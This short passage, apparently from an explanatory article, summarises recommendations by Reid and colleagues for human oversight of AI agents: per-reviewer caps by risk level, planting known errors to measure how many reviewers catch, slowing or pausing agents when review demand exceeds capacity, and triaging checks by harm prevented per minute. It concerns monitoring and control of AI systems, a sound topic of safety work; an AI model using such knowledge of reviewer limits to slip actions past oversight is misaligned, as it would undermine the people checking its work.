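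Every combination still has to fit within the reviewers' time and attention. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk and planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. If the requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In the invented day, a reviewer who already does her limit of 100 checks has to give up some of them to make room for a new rule, and should start with those that prevent the least harm per minute.
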